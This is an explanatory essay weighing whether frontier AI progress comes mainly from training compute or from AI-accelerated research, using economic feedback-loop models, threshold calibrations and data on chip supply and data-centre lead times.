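# Does training compute alone drive frontier AI progress, or does AI-assisted research speed it up?

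## The two views and the terms they use

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies now use AI for much of their own programming. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's post *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026). People disagree about how this affects the pace of progress. Some think the timing of the next model depends on when companies get the chips to train it, regardless of who writes the code. Others think AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that the effect will build on itself.

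The two sides argue over the charts in Anthropic's post, which plot the amount of code merged per person per quarter, the success rate of sessions with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and how often a model picks a better next research step than a human did. The most striking rise comes with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic staff were already using in March 2026. Anthropic takes the charts as evidence that AI is speeding up AI development.

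One commentator offered the reverse account, expressly as a contrarian interpretation. Suppose the vertical axes stand for the speed at which Claude improves, dC/dt, where C is capability. The amount of working code a model writes is also a fair measure of C itself. If the same quantity stands for both, dC/dt is proportional to C, and capability should follow a smooth exponential curve. What the commentator saw was a plateau, a jump and another plateau, which is roughly what one much larger model would leave behind if it simply turned up. (The jump looks a little smoothed because staff take time to learn a new model, and because one of the charts uses moving averages.) The argument has three premises:

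1. Capability depends mainly on training compute, meaning the computation used in the runs that produce a released model.
2. Training compute grows when new data centres and chips come into service, and they come at their own pace.
3. Writing code faster changes neither how much capability a given amount of training compute buys nor how soon the data centres open.

If all three hold, ten times more code is a result of a bigger model and does little to produce the next one. This is the exogenous scale view, which holds that capability depends mainly on training compute and that compute grows regardless of how much work AI does inside the laboratory. The commentator did not claim that research is worthless. A company needs code and research to use new capacity, but they do not create it.

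The shape of the charts supports this less than it seems to. Companies release models one at a time, so progress from a real feedback loop would also appear as jumps, one per release. And the commentator was speculating that Mythos used far more training compute than its predecessors.

The feedback loop view connects the same facts in a loop. A better model makes researchers more productive, so they find better training methods sooner. This raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Higher efficiency then yields a better model from the same chips, and the process repeats. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this the core feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and ask how much a one-unit increase in the current generation's capability raises the capability of the next.

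Cunningham and colleagues mention two scales for measuring capability and warn that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

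The feedback loop works only if each step contributes to the next. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The fixes were useful but probably did nothing for algorithmic efficiency. A count of merged code includes both fixes like these and code that improves training.

Both views can be found within the same company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he still holds the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI build better AI.

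### Making a frontier model

A laboratory needs chips first, and it has to commit to them early. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, refers to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead.

Researchers then test ideas, mostly on models much smaller than the one they plan to release. They might change the architecture, the mix of training text or the rule that adjusts the model's parameters. Many ideas fail, and some work on small models but not on large ones, so researchers test the promising ones again at larger scale. The computation used for all these tests is called experimental compute.

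The main run begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the next predictions slightly better. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Adding parameters or training text increases the number of FLOP.

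Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In an interview summarised in Exame's *Como cada nova versão do Claude se torna mais barata?* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described this stage as in practice inference (running a trained model) with a reward function. This creates a small feedback loop, because whatever makes a model cheaper to run also makes its successors cheaper to train.

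Inference compute is the compute a company uses to run its finished model. Customers use a good deal of it, and so do the coding and research agents inside the laboratory. The agents' share matters a lot here because the feedback loop depends on it.

All of these uses draw on the same pool of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to final training runs, experiments, or Claude's work on the next version of Claude. The shares also differ between companies. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Patel cites an Epoch estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to inference,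 and guesses that the labs' share is now closer to half, or higher.

Construction limits the total supply of chips, but because training shares that supply with customers and experiments, a laboratory can enlarge a training run without waiting for construction by taking chips from those other uses. It can take each chip away only once, though, while the total keeps growing about threefold a year on Patel's figure. Software can also widen the choice of chips. In Anthropic's video for investors, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, the co-founder Tom Brown says that supporting a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, and that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. This didn't increase chip production, but it gave Anthropic another supplier to buy from, so the claim that code never brings compute is slightly too strong.

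### Effective compute

The argument depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Brown's video also has the clearest example of this. Suppose a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. A discovery that Anthropic would call a 4x compute multiplier lets the company train an equally intelligent model with 25 units, or keep using 100 units and get a model that would have needed 400 before.

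More chips and more efficient algorithms can raise effective compute by the same amount. If a laboratory triples its chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold. It also rises sixfold if the laboratory uses six times as many chips without improving its algorithms. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell which happened, so even a very large jump in capability doesn't settle the dispute.

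Training efficiency has certainly improved. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much compute it takes to match the pretraining loss (average error in predicting text) of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a little over 2.5 times a year. They call this a simple measure and add that a fuller one would account for performance on actual tasks and for the possibility that an improvement helps more at some scales than at others. Still, the drop is enough to rule out the crudest version of the premise that capability depends on compute, in which a FLOP yields the same capability whatever the method.

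Mythos also has a second interpretation. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew attention in November to a slide from the company's investor presentation. The slide plots a pretraining compute multiplier from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Coxon reads the curve as faster than exponential and Mythos as one point on it, and he says Anthropic could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the compute it first took. On his reading, the jump came at least partly from better methods, which somewhat weakens the bigger-model explanation.

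The chart is weak evidence, though. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the positions of the points are approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this left the chart with no content, while a former Claude Code engineer called the footnote standard legal wording and took the chart seriously. Infobae also reports a warning that nobody has independently confirmed where the slide came from. Even if the slide is genuine and accurate, it would show that algorithmic efficiency is rising faster and faster, but not whether Claude or Anthropic's human researchers caused the rise. Coxon himself grants that the chart does not strictly imply an explosion driven by software alone.

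Anthropic's share offering also mentions a more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The term is easy to misread here, because the figure is revenue per unit of compute and has no direct bearing on how much computation a model takes to train.

### How far faster work carries

The remaining premise is that faster coding does not change the relation between compute and capability. A useful concept here is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement with respect to research labour were 0.3, an invented figure, ten per cent more labour would make improvement about three per cent faster. Research uplift is the factor by which using AI multiplies the output of researchers or engineers. If an uplift of four has the same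 effect as four times the labour, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 4 to the power 0.3, or about 1.5. A large uplift is therefore compatible with a modest change in the rate of progress. Much of the disagreement over company productivity figures comes from treating uplift and the change in progress as the same number.

The elasticity is low when inputs are complements, meaning that a shortage of one makes more of the other nearly useless. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. Research looks like a substitute for training compute, since a 4x multiplier replaces three quarters of the chips in a run. But researchers find multipliers by running experiments, which also need chips. If research labour and experimental compute are strong complements, a laboratory with many AI programmers will have them waiting for hardware most of the time. The exogenous scale view could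 then be wrong about training compute but still largely right that compute limits progress, because of the compute that experiments require.

Other shortages could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues list data, inference compute for the agents, and human labour, which would be a limit if AI can do only some parts of research and, for example, lacks the taste to choose good problems. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of the code. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, instantaneous coding can at most double the project's speed.

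### Four claims that people run together

At least two other positions lie between "compute is everything" and "AI is about to take off", and many people who think they hold one of the extremes probably hold a position in between. The table uses invented numbers, in which training compute triples every year and human researchers without AI double algorithmic efficiency every year. Each cell gives the factor by which effective compute grows in three successive years.

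| Claim | Chips keep tripling | Chips stop growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute is the only driver | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Research matters, but AI does not speed it up | 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| AI gives a one-off speed-up | 6, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 3 |
| AI produces self-sustaining acceleration | 6, 9, 15 | 2, 3, 5 |

Some people think that research matters but that AI does not speed it up. They agree with the feedback loop view that efficiency matters, and with the exogenous scale view that AI-written code is irrelevant. The contrarian commentator holds roughly this position, but leans heavily towards compute. Others believe in a one-off speed-up. They accept that AI tools help research, perhaps a lot, but think the rate of progress rises once and then stays level because the next model doesn't raise it again.

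In its post, Anthropic conflates the one-off claim with the self-sustaining one. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person would steer far more work than before. But a person who steers ten times as much work has a multiplier of ten. For the acceleration to compound, each new model has to raise that multiplier further while human judgement stays the scarce input. That may happen, but it doesn't follow from the first tenfold gain.

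*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes much the same distinction. The paper uses "recursive gain" for cases where an AI system helps build its successor, and the successor then needs less effort to make another step of similar size or makes a bigger step with the same resources. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to build the next. Most people use the second term less carefully. In a METR note, two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* observe that some writers use it for any feedback from models to better models, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others for development without humans. Two people who both say that recursive self-improvement has begun, or that it hasn't, may therefore be referring to different rows of the table.

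Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think this is not certain, because AI could do all of a laboratory's research and progress could still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the better models don't make up the difference. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the combined strength of the feedback loops passes a threshold, but that strength can later drop back below it as some input runs short.

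## Economic models of the feedback loop

That threshold comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues add AI to his model one link at a time and estimate the strength of each link. The estimates are rough, and changing one of them to another defensible value reverses the answer.

### From Jones's model to the threshold

In Jones's model, the speed at which a technology improves depends on how many people work on it and on how far it has already come. For AI, write A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour. The speed of improvement is then

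dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its output. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the field advances.

If β is 0.5 and efficiency has risen fourfold, the same researchers add twice as much efficiency a year as before. But the base is four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. The laboratory has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady.

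A one per cent increase in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by 1−β per cent. Progress could feed on itself only if this elasticity were above 1, so that the speed of improvement rose by a larger percentage than efficiency. Economists have found it well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report the same result from studies of software and AI algorithms, unless some other feedback loop contributes.

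AI adds the core feedback loop, in which greater efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research, raising efficiency further. The loop's contribution is the product of these two effects. If one per cent more efficiency gives two per cent more capability, and each per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.2 per cent, the loop contributes 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the direct effect in Jones's model, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. With β at 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 and the total is 0.9, just below that threshold. Efficiency would still grow, but more and more slowly unless the laboratory added people or chips.

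The effect of capability on the speed of research is hard to observe in one piece. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduce "research effort", a single quantity that combines human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. After some rearranging, the condition becomes

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

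The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Jones writes it as λ/β. The other two factors are ordinary elasticities.

The return to research matters most if AI takes over the entire development cycle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers this case, in which AI systems do everything from choosing research questions to training the next system. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of these AI researchers, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The other two factors then multiply to exactly 1, and whether progress accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the same case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Replacing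 human labour with AI labour in Jones's equation changes the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β, which is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β, so self-sustaining acceleration is possible even if ideas get harder to find.

### Where the two views part in the model

The contrarian commentator's version of the exogenous scale view assumes that the response of research effort to capability is near zero. On this view, a better model writes more code, but the laboratory does hardly any more of the research that raises efficiency. One of the factors is then close to zero, so the product is too. The claim that compute is the only driver also requires the return to research to be near zero, which is much harder to defend given how far the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen.

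Those who think the speed-up is a one-off accept that the response of research effort was well above zero for a while, but expect it to fall back towards zero.

The strongest form of the feedback loop view requires the elasticity of research progress with respect to experimental compute to be near zero, although people who hold the view don't take any of the three factors to be near zero. The equation with AI labour includes chips only as machines for running AI researchers and has no separate term for experiments. If progress depends heavily on experiments, extra AI researchers contribute less to it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling all the inputs to research effort doubles that effort, so the elasticities of the inputs add up to 1. If experimental compute accounts for 0.7, only 0.3 remains for human and AI researchers together.

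### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from two growth rates. Rising research effort makes efficiency grow faster, but efficiency grows more slowly as new ideas become harder to find. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, these two effects must have balanced, so the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

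Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. For research effort, they average the growth of its inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. These shares show how much each input matters if a company buys more of an input until another dollar on it adds no more to research than a dollar spent elsewhere. They don't know the shares, but research staff and chips have both grown about threefold a year, and they assume that inference was still a small share, so research effort also triples. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

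They estimate how much capability rises with efficiency from the slope of ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute, which is about 6.5. This assumes that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in chips, which may not hold if new methods help large models more than small ones. At that slope, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and tripling it adds about 7.

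That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence. They solve for it instead. If e is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, the condition is

1 × e × 6.5 > 1

and e has to be more than about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore reach the threshold if moving from one to the other made its research about 15% more productive.

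Changing the capability scale wouldn't help either side. If Epoch AI stretched the ECI so that every gap between models doubled, the slope would rise from 6.5 to 13, but each point would be worth half as much research, so the product of the two would stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the uplift per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. The researchers assume roughly no uplift at the start of the period, since studies at the time hadn't clearly shown any. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift. Compounded evenly over 16 points, this comes to about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16), which is less than 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

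Over the whole period, the gain of 16 ECI points corresponds, at a slope of 6.5, to about a twelvefold increase in effective compute. With a return to research of 1, research effort has to rise as fast as effective compute, so the uplift would have had to be about twelvefold, but Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold uplift.

### How the verdict changes with the inputs

Other values in the same formula give quite different thresholds. The arithmetic in the table is not in the paper.

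| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 12x |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% | 3x |
| 10x | 10x | 1.0 | 15% | 12x |
| 3x | 5x | 0.7 | 23% | 37x |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported fourfold uplift, at 9% a point, then exceeds the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. A tenfold rate isn't unreasonable, since Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate of that size for the entire training process, alongside others between 3x and 3.5x. Nobody outside the laboratories can say which is right for current models, because reliable figures for training compute largely stop in 2024.

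A twofold uplift, however, is only about 4% per point, too low for self-sustaining acceleration in every row. The true uplift could realistically be this low, because the survey figure is a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. On these numbers, self-sustaining acceleration requires both fast efficiency growth and a large uplift.

Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. If inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency grew only threefold, each unit of effort produced less progress than the calibration assumes, and AI would have to add more effort to compensate. Inputs may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose inference made up a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else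 tripled. The threshold would then rise from 15% to about 20%.

That adjustment is only safe if inputs have been growing quickly for some time. After a sudden burst of input growth, the growth rate of efficiency takes a while to catch up, and dividing it by the growth rate of inputs before then underestimates the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. A feedback loop would make that rate change, so the method would be less reliable if one existed.

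The average over 16 points can also mislead, because the condition concerns the effect of the next ECI point, and early coding agents probably helped much less than recent ones. If uplift reached only 1.5 over the first ten points and then rose to 4 over the last six, the recent gain would be about 16% a point, just above the threshold, even though the average is still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say that the response is probably increasing, and they limit their conclusion to the period as a whole. Their calibration also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

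### Engineering uplift is not research uplift

The analysis so far has treated a fourfold uplift for staff as a fourfold rise in research effort, which is generous. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gain in research tends to be smaller than the gain on the tasks people use AI for, because labour is only one input to research.

A rough correction can start from an estimate they cite, which puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, four times the labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is roughly 3% a point, well below even the 7% threshold. The correction assumes that labour and experiments can partly substitute for each other. The true figure is lower if they are strong complements and higher if AI can replace many experiments.

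Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how research effort responds to AI capability without relying on engineers' own reports of their productivity. They treat the amount of useful AI labour as the quantity of inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that depends on the model's capability. Under the same assumption about sensible spending, the response of research effort to capability equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by γ, which measures how much quality matters compared with quantity. Older estimates imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on the ECI scale.

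The paper doesn't work out what this implies for a laboratory at the threshold. With γ at 0.3 and a return to research of 1, the laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required share falls to somewhere between a quarter and a half. AI companies don't publish the share they spend this way, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. Still, if a company disclosed that most of its research money now went on inference for its own agents, the feedback loop view would be much harder to dismiss.

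### Naam's more pessimistic estimate

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means a product between 0.1 and 0.2 in the condition above. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a product of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), so the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times as strong. Naam cites the same model, so the gap between the estimates must come mostly from different inputs.

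His follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, mentions one likely reason. Per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If research effort also rose 1.6-fold over the 16 ECI points in the calibration, the product is 0.19 and the loop is about five times too weak. Naam may have calculated his range differently, and this version mixes data from two companies, but it shows how far the estimate drops when someone counts experiments instead of asking staff how much AI helps them. Counting experiments could also understate AI's help, since it ignores any improvement in how well researchers choose them.

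Naam's estimate covers only software. It leaves out the feedback loops through chip design, investment and economic growth, including the loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. He also relies on current data, calls the calibration tentative, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have underestimated AI progress before.

Much of the disagreement is about how useful additional AI researchers are. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. This implies a λ of about 1.4, whereas Jones's model allows at most 1. Naam thinks experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that extra researchers add less than this. In the clearest evidence he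 finds on larger teams, returns are logarithmic or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most as much as the previous one. With such returns, λ falls towards zero as the number of agents grows, and the return to research falls with it.

These experiments are relevant, but they mostly test whether a larger team can solve a harder problem. Some AI research works that way, but a lot of it consists of trying many separate changes to a training process and keeping the ones that work. Naam himself says that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. It is still unclear which kind of work limits progress in efficiency, and the answer could matter more than any other number in his calculation.

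Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated an economic model of the loop. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Harder-to-find ideas do make one less likely, but Jones's equation with AI labour shows that they aren't enough to rule it out.

### Fast progress without self-amplification, and the reverse

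Can an outsider tell which side of the threshold a laboratory is on by watching how fast its models improve? Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, says no. He uses a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes:

R = χ × a / σ

In this formula, a is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that potential is lost because reviewers have no time to check the output or there are no chips to test it on, and χ is the fraction that remains. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder the extra unit of capability makes further progress. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains over successive development cycles, and if R is below 1, its effect fades.

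In an example with invented numbers, an extra unit of capability makes research 30% more productive, half of that gain survives bottlenecks in the laboratory's procedures, and further progress becomes 20% harder. R is then (0.30 × 0.5) / 0.20, or 0.75, and gains fade. If the laboratory reorganises its code review and testing so that 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2 without any change in the model. A laboratory could therefore pass the crossing point at R = 1 by fixing a bottleneck in its own procedures, so the crossing point doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence.

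Burtsev describes his condition as closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Both compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Burtsev's model also includes the delay before a gain leads to a better research tool, and it separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback.

Extra researchers, money or chips raise what Burtsev calls baseline throughput. In the simplest version of his model, higher throughput makes feedback return sooner but also brings on the harder problems sooner, in the same proportion, so R does not change. A company could triple its compute every year and improve its models very quickly while R stayed at 0.5, and another company with R at 1.1 could appear to progress at an ordinary pace. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth in capability is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of self-amplification.

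His formula for conditions near the threshold shows that the crossing would be easy to miss. Suppose R is 1.1, a development cycle takes six months, and gains would fade at a rate of 1 per year without feedback. A small extra gain then grows by only about 6% a year, too little to distinguish from noise on any benchmark. Delay also limits how fast gains can grow. With R at 1.5 and the same six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers or chips the company adds. The company can reduce that minimum only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback.

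Someone would have to measure the strength of the feedback and the rate of hardening over several generations of models to find out which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. Burtsev instead uses illustrative values in his simulations, which he presents as demonstrations of what could happen, without assigning probabilities.

Laboratories also learn from each other by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Burtsev finds that an industry can therefore pass the threshold even if no single company does. For example, if two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other, the number for the pair is 1.1. A calibration that uses only Anthropic's data could therefore understate the strength of the loop across the industry.

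### Acceleration that runs out

In one of Burtsev's examples, progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limit. On his illustrative scale, the current position is 0, the limit is 1, and the hardening rate is 2 divided by the remaining distance. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, R (feedback strength divided by hardening rate) starts at 2.5, drops to 1.25 halfway to the limit, and falls below 1 past 60% of the distance. After that, gains fade. A new scientific idea could restart the process by moving the limit or strengthening the feedback.

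Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. They think AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others. Amdahl's law then applies to compute as it does to time, and the parts that AI can't improve restrict the overall gain. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their theoretical performance, better code can at most double that performance.

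They guess that AI will help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. AI's own abilities could become uneven in the same way. In one version of their model, AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. The loop would then be self-sustaining but have a modest effect on the wider economy. Progress would look explosive in coding and mathematics but barely show in economic output, so looking at only one of these would be misleading.

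### The time one turn of the loop takes

In some models of the feedback loop, growth reaches infinity on a particular date. In Jones's equation, this happens to A if the exponent on A is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Researchers assume that something outside the model would stop growth first. But he thinks the equations make this kind of growth look easier than it is, because they treat feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next one.

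A laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a system, and put that system to work before the improvement can help with further research. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, such as a month, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't reach infinity by that date.

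Capability can still grow very fast when there is a minimum generation time. If each generation takes six months and squares the capability of the previous system, capability that starts at 10 reaches 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year and 100 million after eighteen months. The doubling time shrinks towards zero even though the generation time stays the same. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity on any date. It rarely appears in the usual continuous equations, but it becomes the normal form of very rapid growth once Ord includes a minimum generation time.

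Infinite growth requires each turn of the feedback loop to get shorter, quickly enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Ord uses Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example of AI researchers designing faster computers to run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. But real chip factories don't speed up just because the designers do, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time per turn can get arbitrarily close to zero in any such loop.

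Ord's result does not change Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, because self-sustaining acceleration in their sense requires only that the growth rate keeps rising. It does change what would probably happen after the threshold is crossed. Generation times differ greatly between loops. AI can rewrite the software around a model without training a new one, while a better pretraining method helps only after another training run, and a better chip only after a factory has made it. A laboratory could shorten some of these steps, and progress would speed up as it did. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the laboratory could shorten them no further.

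## How fast data centres and chips arrive, and what can speed them

The exogenous scale view assumes that the pace at which data centres and chips arrive doesn't depend on how much code AI writes. Records of construction and chip sales support this quite well over a single year, but it looks much weaker over five years, mainly because better models earn money that pays for hardware.

### Training runs are growing faster than the chip supply

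Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The chip supply is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising about sixfold in 2023, when companies bought Nvidia's new H100 chips following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, while its earlier estimate was about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

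If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of that compute nearly doubles each year. A laboratory can sustain this for a while by training for longer. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that laboratories could keep up the fivefold pace for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. After that, growth in training compute has to slow towards the growth rate of the chip supply.

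Until new data centres and chips arrive, research can still raise training compute, because a laboratory that has found a promising new method may use more of its existing chips for training.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the total and better chips for the rest, though this split is approximate because the rates cover different periods. AI could therefore increase the compute supply more by helping companies raise money than by helping Nvidia's engineers improve chips.

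Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. A new generation can raise supply abruptly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled.

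### Why bigger steps take longer

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to time how long large American data centres take to reach a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million US homes, after construction starts. The typical time is about 2.1 years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch's database. These figures exclude time spent finding land and getting permits before construction.

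Work on a gigawatt site that opens at the end of 2026 therefore usually began in 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents can't have sped up the decision to build it. This is probably the best evidence for the premise, although agents may have helped with later stages, such as getting software to run on the finished cluster.

Smaller purchases take much less time. Edelman and Ho estimate lead times at different levels of spending, measured from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

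| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre | $10–30 billion | 1–3 years |
| A very large power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
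| A new cutting-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

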